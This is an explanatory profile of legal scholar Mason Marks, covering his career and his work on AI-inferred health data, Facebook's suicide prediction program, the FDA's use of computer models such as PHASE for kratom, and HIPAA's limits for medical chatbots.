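# Mason Marks: physician-lawyer and scholar of health data, AI and drug law

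## Medical and legal training and academic posts

Mason Marks is a legal scholar in the United States who writes about health data, artificial intelligence (AI) and drug regulation, especially of psychedelics. He holds degrees in both medicine and law. Since May 2022 he has taught at Florida State University College of Law in Tallahassee, where he is the Florida Bar Health Law Section Professor. He is also a senior fellow at the Petrie-Flom Center, Harvard Law School's research center for health law and bioethics. In 2021 he helped set up the center's Project on Psychedelics Law and Regulation (POPLAR), which he runs. He is also a visiting fellow at Yale Law School's Information Society Project, which studies how law and information technology affect each other.

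### Two degrees and a patent practice

Marks earned a bachelor's degree in biology at Amherst College in May 2000, a medical degree at Tufts University in November 2011 and a law degree at Vanderbilt in May 2015. These dates, and most that follow, come from his November 2025 CV on the Florida State University College of Law website.

Marks is a physician-lawyer in the sense that he has both degrees, but as far as his CV shows, he has practiced only law. To treat patients in the United States, a medical graduate also needs a state license, which requires at least a year of supervised hospital training. Marks lists no such training, no medical license and no clinical job. Law school normally takes three years, so the three and a half years between his two degrees left little time for clinical training or work.

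Marks began his legal career in patents at the San Francisco office of Knobbe Martens, an intellectual property firm, where he spent the summer of 2015 and stayed as an associate until September 2016. He joined the California Bar in June 2016, the only bar admission on his CV. The "Florida Bar" in his current title is part of the name of his professorship. From October 2016 to December 2017 he was a self-employed business and intellectual property attorney in San Jose. His clients came from the biotechnology, pharmaceutical and medical device industries, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Introducing New Blogger Mason Marks* (2017).

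He also had a second period of legal practice, in drug law, which is missing from the CV. In mid-2021 the law firm Harris Sliwoski announced the launch of POPLAR in a post titled *Harvard Law Announces Psychedelics Law Research Initiative*, which described Marks as one of the firm's attorneys. The firm's profile page, *Mason Marks*, listed his work as advising clients on state and federal controlled substance regulation and licensing. At the time, he was also a member of the Oregon Psilocybin Advisory Board, which advised the state on its program for psilocybin, the psychedelic compound in "magic mushrooms." For part of 2021, he was therefore studying psychedelics law at Harvard, advising a state on it and practicing in the wider field of controlled substances. The firm mentioned all three roles in its post, but they are still worth knowing about when reading what he published on the subject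 in those years.

### Fellowships and faculty posts

Marks has usually held both a faculty appointment and a fellowship. Faculty members teach courses and help run the school. At Florida State he teaches constitutional, administrative, health and drug law, and he has served on the admissions and hiring committees. A fellowship is a place at a research center, often for a fixed term, that mainly gives the holder time to write on the center's subject. Fellows present drafts to one another, and the centers hold conferences and brief officials. The Edmond J. Safra Center for Ethics' *Mason Marks to lead The Project on Psychedelics Law and Regulation (POPLAR)* lists plans typical of such work: academic articles, roundtables with industry and government, and education for courts, legislators and agencies.

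Marks entered academia through fellowships. He was a visiting fellow at Yale's Information Society Project from July 2017 to July 2019, and still had his own practice when he started. For three months in 2017 he was a research assistant to the Yale law professor Ian Ayres, and in February 2018 he became managing editor of the *Yale Journal of Health Policy, Law, and Ethics*. In August 2018 he also began a year as a research scholar at New York University's Information Law Institute, which works on subjects such as privacy and intellectual property. Marks's *Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More* lists this as a joint position with Cornell Tech's Digital Life Initiative.

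He took his first faculty job in August 2019, as an assistant professor at Gonzaga University School of Law in Spokane, Washington. A year later, while still on Gonzaga's faculty, he became a joint fellow-in-residence at the Petrie-Flom Center and Harvard's Edmond J. Safra Center for Ethics. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Welcoming Fellow-in-Residence Mason Marks* (2020), his project was to study how new technologies disrupt the flow of health information in ways that existing privacy laws do not capture.

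In July 2021 Marks became an assistant professor at the University of New Hampshire Franklin Pierce School of Law and a senior fellow at Petrie-Flom. He left New Hampshire for Florida State in May 2022. In November 2023 he returned to Yale's Information Society Project as a visiting fellow, having been an "affiliated fellow" in the interim. He was also a visiting professor at Harvard Law School in the spring and fall of 2024, in addition to his Petrie-Flom fellowship.

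Marks also called himself a doctoral researcher at the Center for Law and Digital Technologies at Leiden Law School in the Netherlands in the author notes to his 2019 and 2021 articles. His CV lists no Leiden degree, and its education section ends with Vanderbilt.

The Petrie-Flom Center's *Mason Marks* gives the dates of his senior fellowship as "2021-2026," which may mean that it ends with 2026. The biography beneath those dates still describes him in the present tense as leading POPLAR. Florida State called him a professor on April 24, 2026, in a news item headed *Professor Mason Marks*. The latest evidence that he holds both jobs is weak, since it comes from an automated scan of the UK press by Bridgehead Communications, a public relations firm, which logged a citation of August 27, 2026 under his Florida State and Harvard titles. The fellowship's listed end date may not settle much,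 because POPLAR has already outlasted its original plan. Cho, reporting on the launch for the *Harvard Crimson* in 2021, described it as a three-year project.

### The order of his subjects

Marks was writing about drug law before investors and the press took an interest in psychedelics. His first piece on the subject came out in *WIRED* on November 5, 2016, days before several states voted on marijuana. In the extract that the law firm Cooley posted as *Want Your Marijuana Startup to Succeed?* (2016), he wrote that inventors could patent marijuana-related inventions even though the drug remained illegal under federal law, and that few people realized it.

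When Petrie-Flom introduced Marks on its blog on October 10, 2017, it said his research focused on AI in clinical decisions and named data privacy among his secondary interests. But both publications it listed, the *WIRED* piece and a law review article on psychedelic medicine due out in 2018, were about drugs. Marks must have written at least a draft of the article while he was still a practicing patent attorney. On October 11, he published an essay on the same blog, *Emergent Medical Data*, which coined that term for health information that AI infers from data with no obvious connection to health. He was therefore writing about both drugs and health data before he had any faculty job.

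The table sets his main subjects beside the posts he held when they appeared in print.

| Period | Main posts | Subjects, with year of publication |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2017 | Knobbe Martens, then his own practice | Marijuana patents (2016) |
| 2017–2019 | Yale; New York University from 2018 | Emergent medical data, first essay (2017); psychedelic medicine (2018); suicide prediction by AI, first essay (2018) |
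| 2019–2021 | Gonzaga; Harvard joint fellowship from 2020 | Suicide prediction, full article (2019); controlled substances and COVID-19 (2020); emergent medical data, full article (2021) |
| 2021–2022 | New Hampshire; Petrie-Flom | Psychedelic patents (2022); AI and regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (2022) |
| From 2022 | Florida State; Petrie-Flom; Yale again from 2023 | Medical chatbots (2023); reform of drug scheduling (2023); freedom of thought (2024) |

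Marks's CV lists thirteen law review articles and essays, including two due in 2026. Judging by their titles, seven are about drug law, four about AI, data and technology companies, and two about freedom of thought, which he argues is a constitutional right to form one's thoughts without interference. The four on technology all date from 2019 to 2022, while work on drug law has appeared every year since 2022. The balance of his writing has therefore shifted toward drug law, a subject he started with.

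Marks continued to write about medical AI after 2022, but for a different readership. He published three short articles in the medical journal *JAMA* with the law professor Claudia Haupt, two on chatbots in 2023 and one on medical disinformation in 2024. His CV lists fifteen articles in medical, scientific and bioethics journals, all published in 2021 or later, after he arrived at Petrie-Flom in 2020. The Harvard connection probably had a good deal to do with that. I. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor who has directed the center, co-wrote six of the fifteen and two of the law review pieces, all of them about psychedelics.

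Marks was also working on freedom of thought by May 2022, when he presented a paper called "A First Amendment Right to Subconscious Information" at a Yale conference, two years before the resulting article came out. His Florida State University College of Law faculty page, *Mason Marks*, now lists drug laws first among his subjects, followed by freedom of thought and other civil liberties, with AI and technology regulation last. This order is nearly the reverse of the one Petrie-Flom used when introducing him in 2017.

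### The laws he writes about

Much of Marks's work is about which statute or agency covers a given activity, and which activities none of them cover. American law has no single regulator for health information or for drugs, and whether an act is lawful can depend on who does it.

Drug scheduling rests on the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, which sorts drugs into five schedules according to their accepted medical uses and their potential for abuse and dependence. Schedule I, the strictest, is for drugs that the government considers to have a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. It has included psychedelics such as psilocybin from the start. Doctors cannot prescribe Schedule I drugs, and scientists may study them only with permission from the Drug Enforcement Administration, which also limits how much anyone may produce each year. In the 2021 interview that Harris Sliwoski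 republished, Marks called this status "a significant legal barrier" to research and said that it kept trials small. States have their own drug laws, which may be looser. Oregon opened a program to sell psychedelics to the public in June 2023 while the federal prohibition stood. Marks discussed this conflict in The Harvard Gazette's *Why regulators may toss cold water on buzz over psychedelics* (2024). Federal policy has since begun to change. *The Psychedelic Horizon* (2026), by the healthcare attorney Shalyn Watkins, describes a 2026 executive order that directs agencies to speed up access to psychedelic drugs.

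The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) separately decides whether a company may market a drug for a particular condition. The company has to show in trials that the drug is safe and effective for that use. The two systems can conflict. By 2021 the FDA had named psilocybin a "breakthrough therapy" for depression that resists treatment, and MDMA (ecstasy) one for post-traumatic stress disorder. That label is for drugs that early evidence suggests may be a substantial improvement on existing treatments. Both drugs were in Schedule I at the time, so for the purposes of criminal law they had no accepted medical use. The FDA also oversees medical devices, including some software, such as programs that analyze medical images to help diagnose disease. Marks discusses the agency in his writing on AI because of this second role.

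The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive practices in most kinds of business. It typically acts after products go on sale, for instance against a company that sold customer data it had promised to keep private. It does not approve products beforehand. The FTC is the main federal regulator for many apps and websites that deal in health information.

The Common Rule, a federal regulation, protects human subjects in studies that federal agencies conduct or fund. Before such a study begins, an institutional review board (IRB), a committee usually based at a university or hospital, must examine the plan, weigh the risks to participants and check how the researchers will obtain consent. A company that uses its own money to experiment on its own users generally doesn't need this approval. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction* (2019), Marks contrasts technology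 companies with hospital researchers on this point.

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) is the law that matters most to Marks's work on data. It was mainly an insurance statute. Evans (2023) writes in the *Florida State University Law Review* that healthcare providers know it best for its Privacy Rule, which took effect only in 2003 and 2004 after long and contentious drafting, and that "seemingly no one is happy with it." Some critics say the rule lets too many people see patients' records, while others say it lets too few.

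Whether HIPAA protects health information depends on who holds it. The law binds healthcare providers, insurers and the contractors who handle records for them. In his 2017 essay, Marks put the fines recorded for the previous year at over $20 million. HIPAA doesn't cover most technology companies, even when they hold equally intimate information. It protects a diagnosis in a hospital's files but not the same diagnosis in a social media post. In *The New(ish) Architecture of Consumer Health and Artificial Intelligence*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, describes patients who use their legal right to obtain their own records and then load them into consumer AI tools, where the records effectively lose their HIPAA status.

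## Health information inferred by AI, and the case of suicide prediction

In his October 2017 essay on emergent medical data (EMD), Marks argued that technology companies no longer need to ask people about their health, because software can work out from shopping records or social media posts that someone is probably pregnant or addicted. This makes the gap in HIPAA matter more. Marks developed the idea of EMD over the next three and a half years, ending with a 72-page article in the *UC Irvine Law Review* in April 2021.

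### From shopping list to diagnosis

EMD comes only from information that reveals nothing medical, even to a doctor, until software has analyzed it. Step counts and sleep records therefore don't qualify. Marks also gives the example of Tom, who writes about his post-traumatic stress disorder in an open chat room. The chat room's owner may sell what Tom writes, but it isn't EMD because any reader can see that it concerns his health. Tom can choose not to disclose his condition, but people don't have that choice with EMD because they don't know they are giving the information away.

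Marks's usual example is the retailer Target. Its statisticians noticed that pregnant customers stocked up on unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester, so the company could send them coupons before its competitors knew about the pregnancies. By 2021, Marks had acknowledged that Target used statistics rather than AI, so the best-known case of EMD doesn't quite meet his definition.

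With AI, the process has five stages. A company or research team first collects digital traces from people whose health it already knows something about. It trains software to find connections between the traces and health conditions. It then gathers traces from a second group, whose health it doesn't know, and runs the software on those traces. Finally, it uses the results, perhaps to choose advertisements or decide who needs help.

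Merchant, Asch and colleagues carried out the early stages in *Evaluating the Predictability of Medical Conditions from Social Media Posts* (2019), which Marks describes in detail. They asked adult patients at an urban academic health system to share their Facebook posts and medical records. Of the 1,772 who agreed, they kept the 999 who had written more than 500 words in the previous five years. They compared these patients' 949,530 posts, which contained about 20 million words, with 21 types of diagnosis. One model used the patients' language, a second used only age, sex and race, and a third used both.

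They scored the models by AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Scores for pregnancy, diabetes and high blood pressure were above 0.7, which the researchers considered strong. Scores for obesity and alcoholism were above 0.6. Psychosis and substance use disorders were harder to detect, though the models still did better than chance. Some of the links were odd, such as the one between diabetes and words like "God" and "pray".

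Marks calls the models' power impressive. Some of it comes from demographics rather than Facebook posts, since age and sex alone are a good guide to who might be pregnant. But Merchant and colleagues found that adding the posts' language to the demographic data improved predictions for 18 of the 21 conditions. Still, the models detected diagnoses that volunteers already had, which is easier than predicting what a stranger will do next.

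Marks contrasts emergent medical data (EMD) with traditional medical data, such as prescriptions and X-rays. Patients usually share traditional data knowingly with licensed professionals, who owe them confidentiality and use tests that researchers have checked over decades. Anyone with enough data and the right software can produce EMD, without a license or proof that the method works. The two kinds of data can also mix in a hospital. If a smart speaker there transcribes a patient saying she is "so blessed" to have her dog, software could treat the religious language as a sign of diabetes.

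### Six legal framings and four remedies

Marks offers six ways to understand EMD mining in law. One is regulatory arbitrage: companies get health information by a route that HIPAA's drafters didn't foresee. Another draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, under which information should flow in ways that suit the setting where people gave it. Uber needs to know that a passenger is going to a clinic, but combining the address with her card purchases to infer her illness would violate that principle. Marks also suggests that EMD mining may amount to practicing medicine without a license, operating an unregulated medical device or conducting unregulated research on human subjects. The sixth, which he takes from the Yale law professor Jack Balkin, treats data-rich companies as fiduciaries. Like doctors and lawyers, they would owe duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality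 to the people they serve, and exploiting users' health information would breach those duties.

The comparison with practicing medicine is the most contentious part of Marks's argument. One objection is that software deals only in probabilities, but Marks replies that doctors do too. Another is that users never asked for a diagnosis, to which he answers that doctors also diagnose unconscious crash victims, who can't ask for one. These are fair answers, but the emergency doctor is trying to treat the victim, while Target was trying to sell lotion. The analogy works better for a company that acts on its prediction by sending someone to the user's home.

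Marks doubted that existing tools would be enough. HIPAA's largest penalty in 2019 was about $1.7 million, which is trivial beside the $34.34 billion that Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned that year. Consent also has limits, because companies bury their terms in long policies and sensors in public places record people who haven't agreed to it. He proposed four other options, which he described as preliminary.

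| Option | How it would work | Drawback Marks concedes |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or limit the collection of digital traces | Companies could not gather the raw material, at least in sensitive settings such as crisis lines | A full ban would also stop automated removal of child abuse images and the tracking of epidemics |
| Regulate the algorithms | Only licensed organizations, or only tested software, could infer health information | Nobody has settled how to test these tools or how accurate they must be |
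| Regulate the uses | The law might allow public health monitoring but forbid advertising | Advertisers could argue that ads matched to people's health serve their interests |
| Require IRB approval | An ethics board would review research on users before it began | Companies could set up in-house boards that lack independence |

### Medical and social suicide prediction

Suicide prediction is a hard case for Marks because its purpose is clearly good. In *Artificial Intelligence for Suicide Prediction* (2018), he divided the field into medical and social suicide prediction. Medical suicide prediction uses patients' records, usually within healthcare, and is subject to HIPAA, medical ethics and the rules on human research. Social suicide prediction uses posts, apps and other consumer data, usually outside healthcare. It falls to the FTC and other agencies that oversee business, which in his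 view had shown little or no interest in it. A hospital has to follow healthcare rules even when it analyzes its patients' social media.

Marks added in a later set of slides, *Medical Versus Social AI Based Suicide Prediction*, that hospitals used their tools mainly for research, while companies used theirs to trigger interventions. The tools with the least published evidence therefore affected people's lives the most. The main exception was the Department of Veterans Affairs, which had put a medical program into use.

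Marks's leading example of medical prediction was *Predicting Risk of Suicide Attempts Over Time Through Machine Learning* (2017), in which Walsh and colleagues analyzed the records of 5,167 adults at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Marks reports an AUC of 0.82 for predicting first attempts 7 days ahead and 0.75 for 720 days ahead. Questionnaires, the traditional method, often did little better than chance. He also cites a larger study by Gregory Simon and colleagues, who used the records of nearly 3 million patients in seven health systems. They got better results by combining records with questionnaires than earlier researchers had from records alone.

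### Facebook's program

Facebook had no such records. In 2017 it began using AI to look for suicidal posts, after dozens of people had broadcast suicide attempts on its live video service. According to Marks, its engineers first tried searching for keywords, but this caught too many students joking that homework made them want to kill themselves. They then trained a machine learning system on posts that friends and family had reported and on moderators' decisions about those posts. The system scores each piece of content and passes the most worrying to human reviewers, who can ask the police to visit the user. There had been at least 3,500 of these "wellness checks" by late 2018. Facebook ran the program in most of its markets but not in the European Union.

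Marks emailed questions to Facebook. A spokeswoman, Emily Cain, told him that the company usually didn't learn how the checks turned out, because first responders kept that confidential. She said that the company audited its moderation, but declined to give details. She also said that the reviewers who contacted police had experience in fields such as law enforcement and suicide hotlines.

These answers support Marks's strongest criticism. If Facebook rarely knows who went on to attempt suicide, it can't train its software on real outcomes or count the cases the software misses. The software may be learning to detect only what friends and moderators find alarming.

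The psychiatric researchers Ian Barnett and John Torous instead blamed the errors on Facebook's practice of comparing each user with the whole population, and proposed a personal model that would track each user's risk over time. Marks replied in May 2019 that more surveillance would only add more poor data. He added that many people attempt suicide on impulse, so a personal history might contain no warning. He wanted Facebook to monitor less, with narrow exceptions such as live broadcasts of suicide attempts.

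### The risks and Marks's recommendations

Marks sorts the dangers into risks to safety, privacy and autonomy. The safety risks include missing people who need help, but he gives more attention to false alarms. A doctor who sees a warning might withhold painkillers or hospitalize a patient against her will, and suicide risk is higher shortly after release from a hospital. A police visit can also turn violent. In 2018, Kansas police responding to a report of a suicide threat shot and killed a teenager, John Albers, as he backed his family's minivan out of the garage.

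Police encounters can be deadly for people with mental health issues. Joshua Skorburg and Phoebe Friesen, quoted in *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance*, count 1,362 such people killed by US police between 2015 and August 2020. But none of the shootings in Marks's article began with a Facebook prediction. His one example involving a Facebook warning comes from a 2014 news report, more than two years before the AI program began. In that case, police detained an Ohio woman although she denied being suicidal. Marks shows that police checks can go badly wrong, but not how often this happened with checks prompted by Facebook.

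Marks is concerned about privacy because companies outside HIPAA could sell their predictions to insurers, lenders or employers. Facebook said it never shared its predictions with advertisers. *Technology companies and medical providers experiment with suicide prediction*, Privacy International's summary of Marks's 2018 op-ed, says users might doubt this because Facebook told advertisers in 2017 that it could identify teenagers who felt "worthless."

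The autonomy risks involve speech and liberty. Platforms may remove posts about suicide, which could discourage people from seeking help. Police can enter a home without a warrant to prevent physical harm, and Marks objects to them doing so based on a secret algorithm. He also pointed out that attempted suicide was a crime in some countries where Facebook ran the program, including Singapore, which has since repealed the offense.

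His published recommendations are fairly moderate. He wants more transparency and a clear way for users to opt out and delete predictions about themselves. He says companies should not use predictions for advertising or share them with third parties, and that referrals to counseling should generally come before police visits. He also wants independent IRBs to approve research and separate committees to monitor programs already in use. He suggests that technology companies could adopt HIPAA-like standards voluntarily, or that new laws could impose stricter ones.

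Marks made a bolder proposal, not included in this list, in a December 2018 op-ed in *The Washington Post*. According to *Scholar Urges FDA Oversight Of Commercial Suicide Prediction Technologies*, he wrote that the FDA could regulate these tools as it does mobile health apps or software-based medical devices. When he returned to the idea in 2021, he thought the agency was moving toward lighter oversight of such software and did not understand harms like discrimination well.

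### How often the warnings would be wrong

Better training data would not eliminate false alarms, because suicide attempts are rare even among people at risk. Marks cites federal estimates that 9.8 million American adults seriously considered suicide in 2015, 2.7 million made a plan and about 1.4 million made an attempt. If a tool predicted an attempt by every adult with serious suicidal thoughts, it would be wrong about at least 8.4 million of them, or six in seven. If it flagged only those with a plan, it would still be wrong nearly half the time.

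A tool can have a good AUC even when most of its warnings are wrong, because AUC doesn't depend on how rare the event is. For example, 1 in 100 patients might attempt suicide, and a tool might catch 80% of them while wrongly flagging 20% of everyone else. Among 10,000 patients, it would flag 80 who will make an attempt and 1,980 who won't, so only about 4% of its warnings would be right.

Walsh's research shows the same effect. All the patients in the 2017 study had self-injury codes in their records, and reviewers judged that 3,250 of the 5,167 had attempted suicide. Attempts were far rarer when Walsh and colleagues tested a model on general hospital patients in *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record-Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* (2021). Even in the highest-risk group, there was one treated attempt for every 271 people.

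More recent evidence is discouraging. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (*PLOS Medicine*, 2025), Spittal and colleagues reviewed 53 studies and found that the algorithms classed as low risk more than half of the people who later died by suicide or needed treatment for self-harm. They judged the algorithms too inaccurate for screening and no better than traditional risk scales. An older review of 17 studies from 2014 to 2020, cited by the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, had rated AI's performance as good, though variable.

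Marks was therefore right about the errors, but probably too hopeful that AI would improve on questionnaires. The review also weakens his contrast between medical and social prediction, at least on accuracy, because the medical tools were unreliable even though they used real medical records under healthcare rules. Published studies did expose those tools' failings, though, and Marks could get no such studies from Facebook.

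### The case for using the predictions anyway

Gregory Simon compares a false alarm in suicide prediction to one from a car's blind-spot warning, which does little harm because the driver only waits a moment before changing lanes. Marks accepts the comparison when the response is gentle, such as a referral to a counselor, but not when it may be a police visit or forced treatment. How accurate a tool needs to be depends on the response it triggers. Calling 271 people to prevent one attempt might be worthwhile, but sending police to all their homes would be much harder to defend.

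In *On Social Suicide Prevention, Don't Let the Perfect be the Enemy of the Good*, James Toomey argued that Marks should have compared Facebook with a worried friend or neighbor, who also makes mistakes and isn't subject to HIPAA when calling the police. In his view, Facebook only had to do somewhat better than that person. Toomey, then a student fellow at Petrie-Flom, had worked for the Cornell University police, where welfare checks were a large part of the job. He saw finding people in immediate danger as emergency work, closer to policing than to medicine.

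This is a good point about the standard of comparison, but Facebook trained its system partly on reports from those same friends. The system could apply their judgment to posts nobody had reported, but it might still miss people whose distress friends fail to recognize.

Toomey also objected to making the program opt-in, since the people who decline might be those most at risk. In his 2019 article, Marks asked only for a way to opt out, but in his 2021 article he preferred opt-in, with users choosing whether Facebook should contact a friend, a health professional or first responders. He feared that people who expected a visit from the police would stop talking about suicide online. Neither Toomey nor Marks had data on how users would behave.

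W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, shares Marks's concern about inferred health data but also sees problems with privacy law itself. In *Problematic Interactions Between AI and Health Privacy* (2021), he argues that current rules protect patients poorly, bias medical AI and favor commercial research over academic work. He calls for a new bargain between patients and the health system over the use of patient data. Marks blames Facebook's poor predictions on its lack of medical records, but he also warns against technology companies obtaining such records. Withholding them protects patients but leaves Facebook without the data he says it needs to predict well. Facebook discussed getting records from hospitals in 2018 but dropped the plan after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal.

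### What happened next

Facebook, now Meta, brought a limited version of its detection tools to the European Union in November 2020. The software could hide or remove posts about self-harm there, but it didn't refer them to human reviewers who might alert emergency services. The company attributed this restriction to European data protection law. Marks had suspected that the law was one reason the program wasn't available in Europe, although he thought the law's exceptions for vital interests and the public interest might permit it.

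The US Federal Trade Commission cited Marks's work in 2023 when it proposed changes to its Health Breach Notification Rule, which requires certain companies outside HIPAA to tell people when their health information has been exposed. The agency discussed "emergent health data," such as health information inferred from a person's location and recent purchases. It finalized the changes in 2024. The rule covers health apps and similar services that keep personal health records, so it probably doesn't cover a social network that privately scores its users' posts. It also applies only after a breach and doesn't stop companies from making the inferences.

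## Proposals for regulating medical AI and data-rich companies

Marks wanted the FDA to oversee suicide prediction software, but he also worried about the software the agency itself relies on. *Automating FDA Regulation*, his 2022 article in the *Duke Law Journal*, examines computer models used in place of patients when the FDA evaluates a drug or device. Marks was interested in the use of AI to regulate, while other legal scholars had mostly discussed how the agency regulates AI.

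### Simulated patients as evidence

The three phases of human trials behind most drug approvals became standard after a 1962 law. Because trials are slow and expensive, the FDA later began to accept surrogate endpoints, such as a laboratory result that tends to accompany better health. Marks considers a simulation's output another surrogate, possibly a less reliable one. In a randomized trial, some people get a treatment and others don't, so a difference between the groups is good evidence that the treatment caused it. A simulation may leave out causes that its builders didn't know about.

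The FDA was already using evidence from computer simulations. In 2011 it accepted a Medtronic pacemaker as safe in MRI scanners based on simulation data alone. In 2018 it completed a trial of a new kind of breast imaging on 2,986 virtual patients, and said the conclusion was comparable to that of a human trial with 600 people. It also gives away a set of whole-body models called the Virtual Family. By 2017, more than 160 device submissions had included predictions from these models.

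Marks accepts that virtual patients have advantages. They are cheap and can't be harmed, and researchers can rerun a simulated trial as often as they like. If a model simulates the control group, every human volunteer can receive the experimental treatment. He thinks a model is probably justified when the alternative is dangerous, as with software that estimates blood flow in the heart from scans and spares patients a catheter.

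His main objections are that nobody knows how far to trust the models and that manufacturers usually build the ones that support their own products. The FDA acknowledged that it had too little human data to check the models against and no established best practices. The agency's device reviewers read the companies' reports without running the simulations, and if the code is secret, outsiders can't tell whether it favors the company.

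The evidence against ordinary surrogates is strong. Marks cites a 2015 review of cancer research, led by Vinay Prasad, in which surrogates correlated poorly with survival in 52% of studies and well in only 23%. The evidence against simulations is weaker, since neither the pacemaker example nor the breast imaging example shows that a simulation was wrong. Tina Morrison, an FDA official, also said in 2018 that modeling did not yet play "a driving role" in the agency's decisions, though the agency wanted it to.

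### The kratom model

Marks's example of a bad model comes from drug law. Kratom is a Southeast Asian tree whose leaves people chew as a mild stimulant or take for pain, sometimes in place of opioids. In February 2018 the FDA's commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, announced that a computer method called PHASE had shown that the plant contains opioids. PHASE uses a compound's chemical structure to predict which receptors in the body it will bind to, and compares the compound with drugs that are already illegal or restricted. It predicted that kratom's best-known compounds, mitragynine and 7-hydroxymitragynine, bind strongly to the receptor on which morphine and heroin act.

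Marks replies that binding is only one part of a drug's effect. The danger also depends on how quickly the body absorbs and removes the drug, how easily it reaches the brain and what happens inside the cell after it binds. PHASE did not account for these factors, and the FDA's own scientists acknowledged most of the omissions in 2019. The law also requires the FDA to weigh eight factors before the Drug Enforcement Administration schedules a drug, including its history of abuse, which no molecular model can predict.

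He also criticizes the training data. In 2020 the FDA added commercial software called Clarity, whose developers had trained it partly on patents, which can describe experiments that nobody has carried out. When Marks searched for "kratom" in a later version of a chemistry database that Clarity used, he found two articles.

In August 2018 Brett Giroir, an official at the FDA's parent department, withdrew the department's recommendation to ban kratom, warning that millions of users might suffer pain or turn to deadlier opioids. Marks says this discredited PHASE. That is partly his inference, because the passages he quotes criticize the FDA's evidence in general, and Clarity arrived too late to have affected the decision. In July 2025 the FDA recommended restricting concentrated 7-hydroxymitragynine products but not ordinary kratom leaf. PHASE may therefore have been right about one compound's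 chemistry but poor at assessing the plant as a whole.

Marks tested PHASE against V&V 40, an engineering standard that the FDA recommends to device makers but not to its own staff. Under the standard, a model's risk depends on how much a decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision would do. Marks rated both factors high for kratom. He notes that the standard doesn't account for a model's benefits, such as saving staff time.

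His recommendations would make models harder to adopt:

- Independent boards, with members from the communities affected, should assess models and have the power to demand changes.
- The FDA should publish an assessment of each model's possible harms, including harms to public health, and invite comment before adopting it.
- It should build its own open models where it can, and demand much stronger evidence for proprietary ones.
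- Companies should disclose their training data, and product labels should describe its quality.
- Regulators should use models only when other methods are too dangerous or don't work.

Sharkey and Fodouop (2022), in *AI and the Regulatory Paradigm Shift at the FDA*, replied that Marks had considered only the dangers of moving from approval trials to monitoring products already on sale. They pointed to pilot projects in which the FDA used language software to search reports of side effects. Marks had cited an earlier federal report co-written by Sharkey, which said the FDA considered its first attempts at this unsuccessful. The disagreement is partly about timing, since better monitoring can catch a harmful drug sooner, but only after people have taken it.

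The FDA has since moved further toward automation. In 2025 it said that AI models of toxicity would help it phase out animal testing for some drugs, and it gave its staff a language model called Elsa. It also issued draft guidance asking drug companies to rate their AI models by influence and consequence, much as Marks had done with PHASE. The guidance doesn't meet his demand for outside review of the FDA's own models, because it covers only those of companies. In *The Audacity of Hype*, Dinerstein saw "tech evangelism" and selective evidence in the plans of two of the agency's leaders, one of them Prasad, whose review Marks had used to argue for higher standards of evidence.

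### One piece of advice, three sources

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 raised the question of who is responsible when software gives medical advice. Marks and Claudia Haupt of Northeastern University addressed it in *AI-Generated Medical Advice* (*JAMA*, 2023). The article surveys the medical uses of models like ChatGPT and discusses whether patients and clinicians need new kinds of regulation, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *Haupts’ “AI-generated Medical Advice—GPT and Beyond” Published in JAMA*.

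Medical law is difficult to apply to AI because it mostly regulates people and their relationships with patients. If a woman who needs urgent care describes her dizzy spells and is advised to rest at home, her legal position depends on who or what gave the advice.

| Source of the advice | Who answers for the mistake | Whether HIPAA protects what she disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor | The doctor, through malpractice law and the licensing board | Generally yes |
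| A doctor using a chatbot | Still the doctor; the developer's liability is uncertain | Yes, and the doctor generally needs a contract with the chatbot company before sharing her details |
| A chatbot she consults herself | Unsettled | Usually no |

A doctor who uses a chatbot remains responsible for the advice. Lawyers often tell doctors to let the software support their judgment without replacing it. Mello and Guha (2023), in *ChatGPT and Physicians’ Malpractice Risk*, suspect that doctors find this guidance unhelpful, since no competent doctor would follow a chatbot blindly.

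If the woman consults the chatbot herself, there may be no professional to sue. Software has no medical license to revoke, and its maker can point to a warning not to rely on it. Matthew Chun, a student fellow writing for the Petrie-Flom Center (2023), thought a claim based on FDA device rules would probably fail. He thought consumer protection law was more promising, though nobody had yet tested it. The health lawyer Meghan O'Connor said in MedCity News' *What Happens When Patients Trust AI Over Their Doctor?* (July 2026) that it was still unclear who would be liable.

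### Privacy and disinformation

Marks and Haupt's second article, *AI Chatbots, Health Privacy, and Challenges to HIPAA Compliance* (*JAMA*, 2023), concerns what happens to the information people type into chatbots. Another *JAMA* article of the time advised clinicians to remove anything that identifies the patient or to sign a contract that binds the chatbot company to HIPAA. Marks and Haupt thought this advice missed the problem. HealthITSecurity's *Examining Health Data Privacy, HIPAA Compliance Risks of AI Chatbots* reports that they argued chatbots could not comply with HIPAA in any meaningful way, and that asking whether they could was "to pose the wrong question."

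HIPAA dates from a time when the main danger was the theft of paper files. Removing names may not protect patients if software can work out who they are. AI can also infer health information that nobody typed in, a point Marks had made earlier about emergent medical data. The authors called for new legal and ethical approaches, and told clinicians not to treat HIPAA compliance as proof that they had protected a patient's confidentiality. The World Health Organization cited the article in its January 2024 guidance on AI models for health.

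Their claim that compliance is impossible now looks too strong. Holland & Hart's *AI Chatbots and HIPAA* treats it as a matter of contracts and settings, and warns that the same chatbot may have a different legal status in a business account than in a consumer one. The claim that compliance isn't enough has held up better. A New York University team has since shown how AI can re-identify anonymized patients, according to Straight Arrow News' *HIPAA promised to keep your medical data secret*. Consumer chatbots usually remain outside the law altogether, as Marks's frequent co-author I. Glenn Cohen explains in Harvard Law Today's *Does HIPAA protect what you tell ChatGPT?*

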